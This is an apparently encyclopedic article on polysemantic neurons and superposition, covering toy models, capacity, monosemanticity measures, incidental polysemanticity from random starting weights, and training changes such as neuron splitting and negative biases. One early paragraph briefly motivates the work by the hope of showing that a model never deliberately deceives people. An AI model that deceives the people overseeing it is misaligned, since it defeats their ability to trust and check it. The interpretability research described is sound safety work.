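# Changing neural network training so that each neuron represents one feature

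## Features, neurons and why they come to be shared

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each hidden layer (one between input and output) consists of units called neurons, and each neuron takes a single value, its activation, for any given input. The weights that determine these values are learned from data, so nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron will respond to, and researchers have to find out after training. They describe a neuron by its features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog" or "is written in French".

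A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. For example, some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. If a neuron in an image classifier activates for both dog snouts and car doors, its activation alone does not show which of the two is in the picture, and any later computation that depends on the difference needs other neurons as well. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported that monosemantic neurons exist in some of the models they had studied but seem to be rare in large language models.

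Several groups have tried to change training so that more neurons are monosemantic. They alter the starting weights and biases, add penalties or noise, or change the activation function or the connections between layers. The motivation comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Elhage and colleagues connect it to safety. They would like to show that a model never does certain things, such as deliberately deceiving people, and they think a complete list of the model's features would be a large step towards that. If every feature had its own neuron, a list of the neurons would be a list of the features. They add that the list would not be enough, because a model that represents the world well will probably have a feature for deception anyway. Researchers would still need to show that this feature plays no part in certain computations.

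### Superposition in a toy model

A layer with m neurons produces m numbers, called its activations, which can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues take the view that a network represents each feature as a direction in this space. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum of xᵢwᵢ over all the features. At most m directions in the space can be at right angles to one another, but a great many more can be nearly at right angles. A network is in superposition when it uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than the layer has dimensions. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of others, which is called interference.

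To study this, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model, a small network with synthetic data whose true features they knew. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden values, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n and the columns of W are the feature directions. It then rebuilds the input as

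x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here b is a bias, a constant that shifts each output up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, so the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

One set of runs had 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with importances that fell by 30 per cent from each feature to the next. A version without the ReLU always kept only the five most important features. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was present in every input, but it began to represent more than five as the features became sparser. The less important features were the first to share a dimension, initially in antipodal pairs, meaning two features that point in exactly opposite directions.

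*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses the smallest case to show why sharing can lower the loss. A single hidden number has to store two independent features, each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). The network can store the first feature and always output 0 for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it can store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, an error of 1 on each. That happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p², which is less than p whenever p is below one half. For features that occur in one input out of twenty, the expected error is 0.05 if the network drops a feature and 0.005 if the features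 share the hidden number.

The ReLU is essential here because the best purely linear reading of h accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. When two features form an antipodal pair, the interference that one causes in the other is always negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, though it also weakens the signal a little. Elhage and colleagues showed that the loss splits into terms according to how many features are present at once, and that when features are very sparse, the terms for zero and one feature dominate. Negative interference adds nothing to the loss in those terms.

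Superposition makes certain combinations of features indistinguishable. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. If red, green and blue are represented by three arrows in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, a dark red (one third red, nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If at most two of the three colours ever occur together, each point stands for only one mixture.

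Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension, ten for each setting, while varying the second feature's relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and how often the features occurred. The second feature was dropped, shared the dimension with the first or had it to itself, and the change from one outcome to another was abrupt. They found this somewhat encouraging because it suggests that a network may have a regime entirely free of superposition. They also expected that regime to be a serious disadvantage for language models, which hold information about people who turn up in fewer than one in a million tokens (the word fragments that such models process). They were doubtful how far the details of such a small model apply to real networks.

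### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Sharing comes in degrees, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put a number on it. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The numerator measures the length of the feature's direction, and the denominator adds to that the feature's overlap with every other feature. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2, each of the three colours above has 2/3, and a feature that the network ignores has 0. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that Elhage and colleagues had used the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality".

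Training then amounts to dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. At the best division, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot lower the loss, so extra capacity must lower the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that holds part of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still lower the loss at a rate above λ once it has one, and gets no capacity if even the first bit would lower the loss at a rate below λ. Sharing dimensions is worthwhile if each further bit of capacity helps less than the last. If each helps more, the best division gives every feature either a full dimension or nothing.

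Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network that has to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and share a kurtosis k, the average of x⁴. A normal distribution has k = 3, which is an excess kurtosis of zero; features that are usually absent and occasionally strong have a much higher value. When k exceeds 3, the solution is:

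- a feature with vᵢ above λ gets a dimension of its own;
- a feature with vᵢ below 2λ/(k − 1) gets none;
- a feature between these limits shares.

A feature that is zero in ten inputs out of eleven, and otherwise equally likely to be plus or minus some fixed amount, has a kurtosis of 11. At that kurtosis, features share if their importance is between λ/5 and λ, and a feature with an importance of 0.6λ gets exactly half a dimension. When the kurtosis is 3 or less, no features share.

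This happens because the loss has two parts. One penalises errors in the features' real effects on the output, and its weight grows with k. The other penalises spurious effects, which arise only because directions overlap, and its weight stays fixed. Heavier tails therefore make it worth tolerating more spurious effects to capture the real ones. Scherlis and colleagues compared the theory with trained networks of 6 features and 3 neurons, and reported that its predictions held up for a range of other activation functions in two-layer models. However, the calculation concerns an optimum for independent features and doesn't show whether training reaches it.

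### When a neuron is more than an arbitrary axis

Rotating all the feature directions together does not change capacity. A feature can therefore have a whole dimension to itself even when that dimension runs diagonally across many neurons, none of which has a single meaning. This is why polysemantic neurons and superposition are distinct. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two features lie along two neuron axes. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes each neuron carry a mixture of both, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost.

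In the first toy model of Elhage and colleagues, nothing prevents such a rotation. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the network gives the same output for every input. It makes little sense to ask what the third hidden unit of that network means, because an equally good network exists with entirely different axes. The same is true of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words.

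A layer has a privileged basis when something in the network or its training treats the axes differently from other directions. The usual cause is an activation function that acts on each unit separately. An L1 penalty on the activations, which is a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of their absolute values, would also create a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues generally reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, because it only makes sense to ask whether a unit has one meaning when the basis is privileged.

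They tested the effect by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer. With 10 features and 5 neurons, they trained 1,000 networks for each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. The features now lined up with the neurons. When features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As features grew sparser, neurons came to represent two features and then more, and some networks had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The same pattern appeared in a network that had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, a task that requires the ReLU. The neurons that represented the most important features tended to be monosemantic. So a privileged basis makes monosemantic neurons possible and, in these small networks, likely when there are enough neurons for the features represented, but it does not guarantee them. A change to training may reduce superposition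 but still leave neurons responding to several features, or it may line up some features with neurons while others continue to overlap.

### Forced and avoidable sharing

When a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues state this as a pigeonhole argument, and they describe the usual situation as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. No choice of starting weights can prevent this sharing. Avoiding it requires a wider layer, which takes more computation, or fewer features, which reduces accuracy.

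Features can share neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. This happens when the directions that represent the features are rotated relative to the neurons. It also happens in incidental polysemanticity, where random starting weights put several features on one neuron and training leaves them there. In principle, this kind of sharing can be avoided without losing any features, and it is the natural target for a change in the training procedure.

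In a real network, we can't tell which kind of polysemantic neuron we are looking at from the neuron alone. To demonstrate superposition, we have to show that feature directions overlap and that more features can be recovered than there are dimensions, and a collection of neuron descriptions shows neither. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from each cause. The proportions matter because a method that removes only avoidable sharing could have a large effect in one network and almost none in another.

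### Measuring monosemanticity

In a toy model the features are known, so researchers can switch them on one at a time and record how each neuron responds. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used these responses to calculate a ratio r, which is a neuron's strongest response to a single feature divided by the sum of its responses to all features. Suppose a neuron gives 0.9 for "dog", 0.2 for "car", 0.1 for "tree" and zero for everything else. Then r = 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responded equally to all 512 features in their experiments would score about 0.002. Jermyn and colleagues generally counted a neuron as monosemantic if r was above 0.999. This threshold is so strict that a neuron with a response of 1 to one feature and 0.002 to a second fails it. They called r a rough measure and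 the threshold arbitrary.

The ratio r has other limitations besides requiring known features. It is computed with each feature presented alone and at full strength, so it misses a neuron that fires only when two features occur together. A neuron that never fires scores zero and counts against the network as a polysemantic one would. Because r describes neurons, it also doesn't measure superposition. If two features at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees, a neuron can have r = 0.5 even though the layer has no superposition.

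Real images and text come with no list of true features, so researchers use labels instead. A common measure is an entropy score. Researchers take the neuron's average activation for each class of input, divide by the total so that the shares qᵢ add up to 1, and compute −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. The score is 0 bits for a neuron that responds to a single class, 1 bit for one that responds equally to two, and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. *TopK Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models with two scores, one over individual tokens and one over groups of tokens with related meanings. A low value on the second score means that the neuron's high activations fall on words with related meanings.

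However, classes are a poor stand-in for features. A neuron that detects only fur is monosemantic but has high entropy because it responds to dozens of animal classes, while a neuron that mixes two unrelated features found in the same class has low entropy. Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on how fine the labels are. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. Scores built from averages also miss a distinction among neurons that respond to several concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that some of these neurons respond to different concepts at clearly different strengths, so the concept can still be identified from the activation, while for others the ranges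 of activation overlap completely.

Some measures use the inputs that activate a neuron instead of class averages. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a neuron by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) takes the image patches with the highest activations, checks whether they fall into separate clusters that match class labels, and compares the result with what chance would produce. The comparison with chance is sensible because Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), whose result Shi and colleagues cite, found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for real neurons. Top examples can also make a neuron seem closer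 to representing a single feature than it is. In the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and others with small weights, so nearly all the strongest activations came from the primary feature and the mixing showed only among the weaker ones.

Researchers usually address polysemantic neurons after training, by using a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a much longer list of values, few of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each value will represent one feature. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) defines the autoencoder's loss as the squared error of the reconstructed activations plus an L1 penalty on the longer list.

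Such an autoencoder also offers a way to count features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) takes the entropy of the autoencoder values' shares of total activity, this time with natural logarithms, and raises e to that power. Four equally active values count as four features. If one value has 97 per cent of the activity and three others have 1 per cent each, the count is about 1.2. Dividing the count by the number of neurons gives an estimate of features per neuron, and so of superposition, but doesn't show whether any one neuron has a single meaning. The estimate also depends on the quality of the autoencoder, which may split one feature of the network over several values and so inflate the count. More troublingly, Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points do nearly as well on several standard evaluations as fully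 trained ones.

In language models, words with several senses distort these scores. A neuron that fires for "bank" meaning a lender and "bank" meaning a riverside looks polysemantic, but it may be responding to the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens. They took 407 words with at least two senses, built pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither, and compared neuron activations at the word in question. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two sentences with the same word in different senses produced more similar activations than two sentences with different words of the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Sparse autoencoders still had this problem. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active for these words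 responded to both senses alike, and an autoencoder with four times as many features gave about the same result.

The size of the distortion is easy to overstate. Among neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of the activating input pairs shared a word form, but that figure covers only inputs containing words with several senses, and Ait Hou and Hwa warn against treating it as a general rate of inflation. One could also argue that "contains the word bank" is itself a property of the input, so a neuron that detects it has one meaning. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for word forms in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons changed category in one middle layer and 10.4 per cent on average over all layers. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since the correction covers only the 50 neurons that detect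 each word most reliably. The correction also requires text in which people have marked the sense of every word, and few such collections exist.

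## How random starting weights put two features on one neuron

A network starts training with random weights, so by chance some neurons respond slightly more than others to any given feature. Training tends to strengthen these responses until the network represents the feature well. If one neuron starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both while other neurons stay unused. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that this can happen in networks with ample neurons for every feature. They had described the mechanism in a 2023 forum post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, using a toy model simple enough that they could predict the number of shared neurons.

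### A model with enough neurons

The model is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It has n features and m hidden neurons, where m ≥ n, so every feature could have its own neuron. It resembles the first toy model of Elhage and colleagues but has no biases. Each feature i has an encoding Wᵢ, a list of m weights, one per neuron. The network uses the same weights to encode features into the hidden layer and to decode them.

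Every training input contains exactly one feature, at a strength of 1. When that feature is i, the hidden activations are simply the numbers in Wᵢ, and the output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ). The correct output is 1 for feature i and 0 for all the others. Training therefore minimises

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ].

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the encoding, and ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The first term is the error on the feature that is present, and the second is the error from false outputs for absent features. The third is an L1 penalty on the activations, with strength λ. In this model the activations are the encoding itself, so an L1 penalty on the weights would be the same.

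The reconstruction is perfect if every encoding has length 1 and no two encodings have a positive dot product. A monosemantic network, with one neuron per feature, meets both conditions. A network in which "dog" and "aeroplane" form an antipodal pair, with weights of +1 and −1 on the same neuron, also meets them. The neuron can take the value −1 because the hidden layer has no activation function. Each feature adds an L1 penalty of λ in either network, so both networks have the same loss. The starting weights and the course of training determine which arrangement results.

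### Why one neuron is left for each feature

Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Apart from a constant factor of 4, which Lecomte and colleagues drop, each encoding changes at the rate

dWᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ).

They describe the three terms as forces. Feature benefit lengthens an encoding that is shorter than 1 by increasing all its weights in proportion to their size. Interference pushes apart encodings that point in similar directions. Regularisation, which comes from the L1 penalty, moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, whatever its size.

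Without interference, an encoding develops independently of all the others. A weight of size w grows by (1 − ‖W‖²)w from feature benefit and shrinks by λ from regularisation. These are equal when

w = λ/(1 − ‖W‖²),

so weights above this threshold grow and weights below it shrink. Take an encoding with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and a λ of 0.012. Its squared length is 0.98, which puts the threshold at 0.012/0.02 = 0.6. The largest weight grows at a rate of 0.004, while the other two shrink at rates of 0.002 and 0.006.

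The threshold rises as training goes on. The encoding's length soon settles near the point where feature benefit and regularisation balance, where 1 − ‖W‖² ≈ λ‖W‖₁/‖W‖². Substituting this into the formula for the threshold gives ‖W‖²/‖W‖₁, an average of the weights in which larger ones count for more. An average lies between the smallest and largest values, so some weight is always below the threshold until only one remains. The weights keep their order as this happens. If a and b are two positive weights in the same encoding, λ cancels out of the difference between their growth rates, and the gap a − b grows at the rate (1 − ‖W‖²)(a − b). The neuron with the largest starting weight therefore stays ahead and ends up representing the feature alone, which is called the winner-take-all dynamic.

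The number of nonzero weights in an encoding falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is training time, and reaches one when t is around 1/λ. Lecomte's published code, *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding*, simulates this with interference switched off, starting with 100,000 neurons and a λ of 0.00001. The formula it plots alongside the simulated values gives about 94 nonzero weights at t = 10,000 and one at t = 100,000.

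### When two features have the same strongest neuron

Interference has little effect at first. The starting weights are random, with a mean of zero and a spread of about 1/√m, so the dot product of two encodings is small and as likely to be negative as positive. The positive dot products also shrink quickly during training. Interference becomes important later, when two encodings have lost most of their weights but still share one neuron. The outcome then depends on the signs of the two weights on that neuron.

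If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. No force then acts between the two encodings, so both features stay on the neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a benign collision because it doesn't harm the output.

If the signs are the same, the dot product is positive and interference pushes both weights toward zero. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Their product is 0.24, so interference reduces the larger weight at a rate of 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 and the smaller at a rate of 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144. The smaller weight usually falls to zero, although sometimes both do. A feature that loses its weight here has to rely on another neuron. This is a malign collision. It harms the output until training removes it, and the neuron doesn't end up representing both features.

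The number of shared neurons follows from a short calculation. All neurons start out alike, so the chance that two given features have their largest weight on the same neuron is 1/m. The signs are opposite half the time, which makes the chance of a benign collision 1/2m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, or about n²/2, so the expected number of shared neurons is

n²/2 × 1/2m = n²/4m.

Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. They reported that the number of polysemantic neurons scaled as n²/m and that the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Every weight ended either at zero or close to ±1. The experiment matters because the derivation is informal once all three forces act together, and they could not prove how often the largest starting weight remains the largest after malign collisions with other features.

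For 256 features, the formula gives these values:

| Neurons (m) | Expected shared neurons | Features that share | Weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 (50%) | 65,536 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 32 (12.5%) | 262,144 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 8 (3%) | 1,048,576 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 2 (0.8%) | 4,194,304 |

The last row is outside the range of the experiment. In the first row, 64 neurons represent two features each, 128 represent one each, and 64 represent none. Those 64 empty neurons are exactly enough to separate every pair.

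Adding neurons is an inefficient way to fix this. Doubling the width only halves the number of shared neurons, and getting down to one shared neuron takes about n²/4 neurons for n features. That is 64 neurons per feature when n is 256. For 10,000 features, it would be 25 million neurons, or 2,500 per feature, and 250 billion weights in a single layer. If superposition were the only problem, 10,000 neurons would be enough. Jermyn and colleagues also found, in different toy models, that wider layers were more monosemantic but took more computation.

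A similar number appears in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), which proves that a method of training sparse autoencoders can recover features. The proof assumes at least n² neurons for n features. With that many, it is very likely that every feature has its own neuron that starts out strongly aligned with it and much less aligned with every other feature. This width is sufficient for the proof, but a narrower autoencoder may also work.

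### Features that occur together

A reader of the 2023 post objected that the result probably depends on the training data, which never contain two features at once. When features do occur together, a benign collision becomes harmful because the two cancel and the network outputs neither. The reader predicted that if each feature appeared independently and often enough, polysemanticity would fall sharply and probably disappear with enough training. Lecomte and colleagues replied that the assumption was fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test it. The reader found this plausible but still wanted to see the rate of co-occurrence varied in the model.

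The equations suggest that each side could be right at different rates of co-occurrence. Suppose two features occur independently with probability p and share a neuron, with weights near 1 and −1, and the first feature also has a small weight ε on a second neuron. When both features are present, this small weight raises the first feature's output from zero to ε², which lowers the squared error by about 2ε². It also adds λε to the L1 penalty whenever the first feature is present. With the factor of 4 dropped as before, the small weight grows if it is above λ/p and shrinks to zero otherwise.

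The simulation used a λ of 0.00001, so the limit is 0.0002 if each feature occurs in one input out of twenty. A typical starting weight in a layer of 1,024 neurons is about 0.03, which is above that limit, so inputs that contain both features could move one of them off the shared neuron early in training. If each feature occurs in one input out of 10,000, the limit rises to 0.1 and the sharing should usually survive. Once the L1 penalty has reduced all the other weights to zero, the pair cannot separate at any p, because a tiny weight brings almost no benefit and still incurs the penalty. This is a rough calculation for two features on their own, not a published result, and nobody appears to have run the experiment the reader asked for.

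Some related work supports the prediction that features separate onto different neurons when they occur together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives conditions under which each neuron of an optimal linear autoencoder represents one variable, given that activations cannot be negative and high activity is penalized. The variables separate if their joint range is spread out enough, whether or not they are statistically independent. If two features never occur together, the part of that range where both are high is empty, so separation should be less likely. However, the theory describes the optimal solution rather than the effect of random starting weights, and because activations cannot be negative, two features cannot share a neuron by having opposite signs.

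*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) tracks where features end up in a small network that evaluates logical formulas. The inputs have several variables switched on at once, and most of the examples use 16 or 32 neurons. A feature tended to end up at a neuron whose random starting weights were already close to the pattern needed to detect it. Training also abandoned some equally close matches, mostly at neurons that several other features were using. In one run, Bebchuk and Shavit kept only a quarter of the weights and retrained the network. One neuron was on course to detect four patterns, and training moved one of them to a less crowded neuron. Here too, the random starting weights strongly influenced where features ended up but didn't fully determine it. The network worked in superposition, so its neurons still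 represented several features each.

When two features occur together very often, the overlap can make neurons less clean instead of cleaner. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows that sparse autoencoders merge two features when the probability that both are present in the same input is high. This probability can be high even if the features are uncorrelated. The features merge because training favors both accurate reconstruction and few active units, and representing two features with one unit reduces the number of active units.

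### Where the dynamic holds

The L1 penalty is essential to the toy model. Lecomte told a reader that without it, every neuron would have nonzero weights for every feature, but that this would mean little because the layer would have no privileged basis. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that few people train networks with such a penalty, and that privileged bases in modern networks mainly have other causes. It leaves open whether activation functions or the rescaling of activations between layers produce the same winner-take-all dynamic. The 2024 paper names noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity.

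In the model above, neurons compete for each feature, and one neuron can end up with two. In other networks, features can compete for each neuron instead. Random starting weights still determine which feature the neuron represents, but it ends up with only one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves a result of this kind for small networks that add numbers modulo a prime, where the features are waves of different frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. If they all have the same strength, the one whose starting phases are closest to alignment comes to dominate that neuron.

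*Feature Purification* (2020) describes a similar process in a theoretical model of image recognition and illustrates it with AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. When a neuron's starting weights favour one feature strongly enough, the neuron aligns with that feature faster than with any other. In that model, a layer with only slightly more neurons than features has at least one such neuron for every feature, so the very large widths implied by n²/4m aren't needed. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) likewise finds that the starting weights can lead simplified networks to develop either specialised or shared neurons. The collision count therefore applies to one kind of training, and nobody has shown how common that kind is.

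In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from networks with many spare neurons. They trained networks of 4,096 neurons to predict a number from inputs that fell into 25 clusters. Within each cluster, that number depended on a single direction in the input. They called a neuron specialised if its weights lay almost entirely along the directions relevant to one cluster, and monosemantic if that cluster also accounted for more than half of its activity, measured by squared activation. This standard is far looser than the ratio of 0.999 that Jermyn and colleagues used.

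With ReLU, about 3,880 neurons were active, meaning they contributed to the output. Only 16 per cent of these were specialised, and 66 per cent of the specialised neurons were monosemantic, so about one active neuron in ten was both. With GELU, a smoother activation function, 431 neurons were active. Of these, 78 per cent were specialised, but fewer than half of the specialised neurons were monosemantic. When Abedsoltan and colleagues gave the active neurons random directions as a comparison, none counted as specialised.

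If each cluster is treated as one feature, n²/4m predicts 0.04 shared neurons for a network of this size. However, the ReLU networks had about 600 specialised neurons for 25 clusters, so a cluster did not end up with a single neuron, and most active neurons weren't specialised for any cluster. The experiment doesn't test the objection about co-occurring features, because every input came from exactly one cluster.

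### Duplicating a shared neuron

Because incidental polysemanticity comes from the starting weights and the course of training, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that "nudging the trajectory of learning" could remove it without changing the architecture. The example it gives is to split a neuron that represents two features:

1. Make a copy of the neuron.
2. Halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that together they have the same effect on later layers as before.
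3. Add a small amount of noise to the incoming weights of each copy.
4. Continue training for a few more steps.

Lecomte and colleagues hoped that the copies would diverge until each represented one of the features. They did not report trying this, and nobody else appears to have published a test. *Net2Net* (2015) had already used the same operation, but to widen a trained network without losing what it had learned, not to separate features. It added a little noise so that the copies would not stay identical.

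The toy model's equations predict that the proposal will work only about half the time, although Lecomte and colleagues did not draw this inference. In a benign collision, for example, a neuron might have a weight of +1 for "dog" and −1 for "aeroplane". Incoming and outgoing weights are the same in this model, so both must be divided by √2 to keep the output unchanged when the neuron is split into two copies. Each copy then has weights of +0.71 for dog and −0.71 for aeroplane, before the noise makes them slightly unequal.

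The two features don't interfere with each other, because they have opposite signs on both copies, so their dot product stays negative and the ReLU removes it. Feature benefit and regularisation then act on each feature separately, as they did in the original training. "Dog" ends up on the copy where its weight starts slightly larger, and "aeroplane" ends up on the copy where its weight starts larger in absolute terms. If the noise is independent, so are these two outcomes. Half the time the features end up on different copies, and half the time they end up on the same one, leaving the other empty. With k copies, the chance that the features still share a neuron is 1/k.

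In the network with 256 features and 256 neurons, repeating the procedure should reduce the 64 shared neurons to about 32 after one round, 16 after two, and one after six. The copies could go into the network's 64 empty neurons, so the layer would not need to be wider. But the process would take longer than "a few more steps". After the split, the gap between a feature's two weights grows at a rate of about 1.4λ. If noise initially makes the weights differ by 2 per cent, it takes a time of roughly 3/λ before only one copy represents the feature, compared with around 1/λ for the original sparsification.

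In this model, the features should separate every time if, instead of nudging the weights randomly, we add the same small positive amount to all the incoming weights of one copy and subtract it from those of the other. This makes the dog weight larger on the first copy and the aeroplane weight larger in absolute value on the second. It would also help if some inputs contained both features. The loss would then fall when the features move to different copies, because they no longer cancel, but would not fall in this way when they move to the same copy. Duplication might therefore work better on realistic data than on the data for which Lecomte and colleagues proposed it.

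In this toy model, the copies drift apart only because of the L1 penalty. Two weights of 0.71 add up to 1.41, while a single weight of 1 has the same effect and a lower penalty. Without the penalty, and with one feature per input, the loss would be the same however the features were divided between the copies. *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures* (2019) describes the general condition by calculating, for each neuron, whether the loss would fall if two copies of it moved slightly apart, and in which direction. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) calls a neuron splitting stable if no direction lowers the loss, because gradient descent pushes its copies back together. Noise would not separate those copies, even if the neuron represented two features.

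Two recent studies come close to testing the proposal. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) starts all the neurons of a network with the same feature and the same contribution to the output. The neurons differ only in how they divide that contribution between incoming and outgoing weights, which doesn't affect the output at the start. During training, they take on different roles, and some become redundant. Copies of a neuron can therefore become different even without noise in their direction. But because the neurons all start with one common feature, the experiment doesn't show whether two features would separate.

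Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split neurons in image models that are already trained. They collect the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly and calculate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each activation. They then group regions with similar patterns of contributions into clusters, treat each cluster as one concept, and replace the neuron with several subunits, one per cluster. Each incoming weight goes to the subunits for which it matters most, or to all of them equally if there is no clear difference.

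The parts of each weight add up to the original weight, so the subunits sum to the original neuron's value before its activation function, and the model's output does not change. Bağcı and colleagues found that the subunits were more monosemantic than the neurons they replaced in several models, including DINOv2, a large image model. The duplication proposal relies on noise and further training to separate the features, while this method uses the network's own connections to decide which weights belong together. However, the subunits are added together again before the next layer, which still receives the original mixture of features.

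## Starting biases and learning rates

With ReLU, a negative bias keeps a neuron's output at zero until its weighted input outweighs the bias. In toy networks with more neurons than features, Jermyn and colleagues found that monosemantic neurons had negative biases and polysemantic neurons had positive ones. They then started training with negative biases and obtained many more monosemantic neurons, usually without a higher loss. Negative starting biases act before any neuron has come to represent a feature, whereas duplicating a neuron can separate features that already share it.

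### The network and its tasks

There are 512 features. Each is present in an input with probability ε = 1/64, at a random strength between 0 and 1, so an input contains about eight features on average. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list of strengths, f, into 64 numbers, x = Pf. The features' directions therefore overlap before the network receives them. The network computes

h = ReLU(L₁x + b) and y = L₂h,

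where L₁ and L₂ are weight matrices and b contains one bias for each neuron in the hidden layer. By default there are 1,024 neurons, twice as many as there are features. Training changes L₁, L₂ and b but never P. The second weight matrix allowed Jermyn and colleagues to vary the number of neurons without changing the number of features or inputs.

They trained such networks on three tasks, each with a squared-error loss:

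- The feature decoder has to recover all 512 strengths from the 64 numbers.
- The re-projector has to output Qf, where Q is another fixed random matrix that compresses the features into 64 numbers.
- The absolute-value calculator receives P(f₁ − f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are two separate lists of strengths. It has to output the absolute value of the difference for each feature.

Most of the experiments used the decoder. In some experiments, the features had very unequal frequencies, which fell off roughly as word frequencies do in language. Every training batch contained new random examples, so the training loss also measured how well a network performed on inputs it had never seen.

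### Equal losses, different neurons

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Jermyn and colleagues trained decoders at several learning rates, with starting biases close to zero. The finished networks had almost the same loss, though it was slightly lower at high learning rates. However, many neurons were polysemantic at low learning rates, while most features had a dedicated neuron at high ones.

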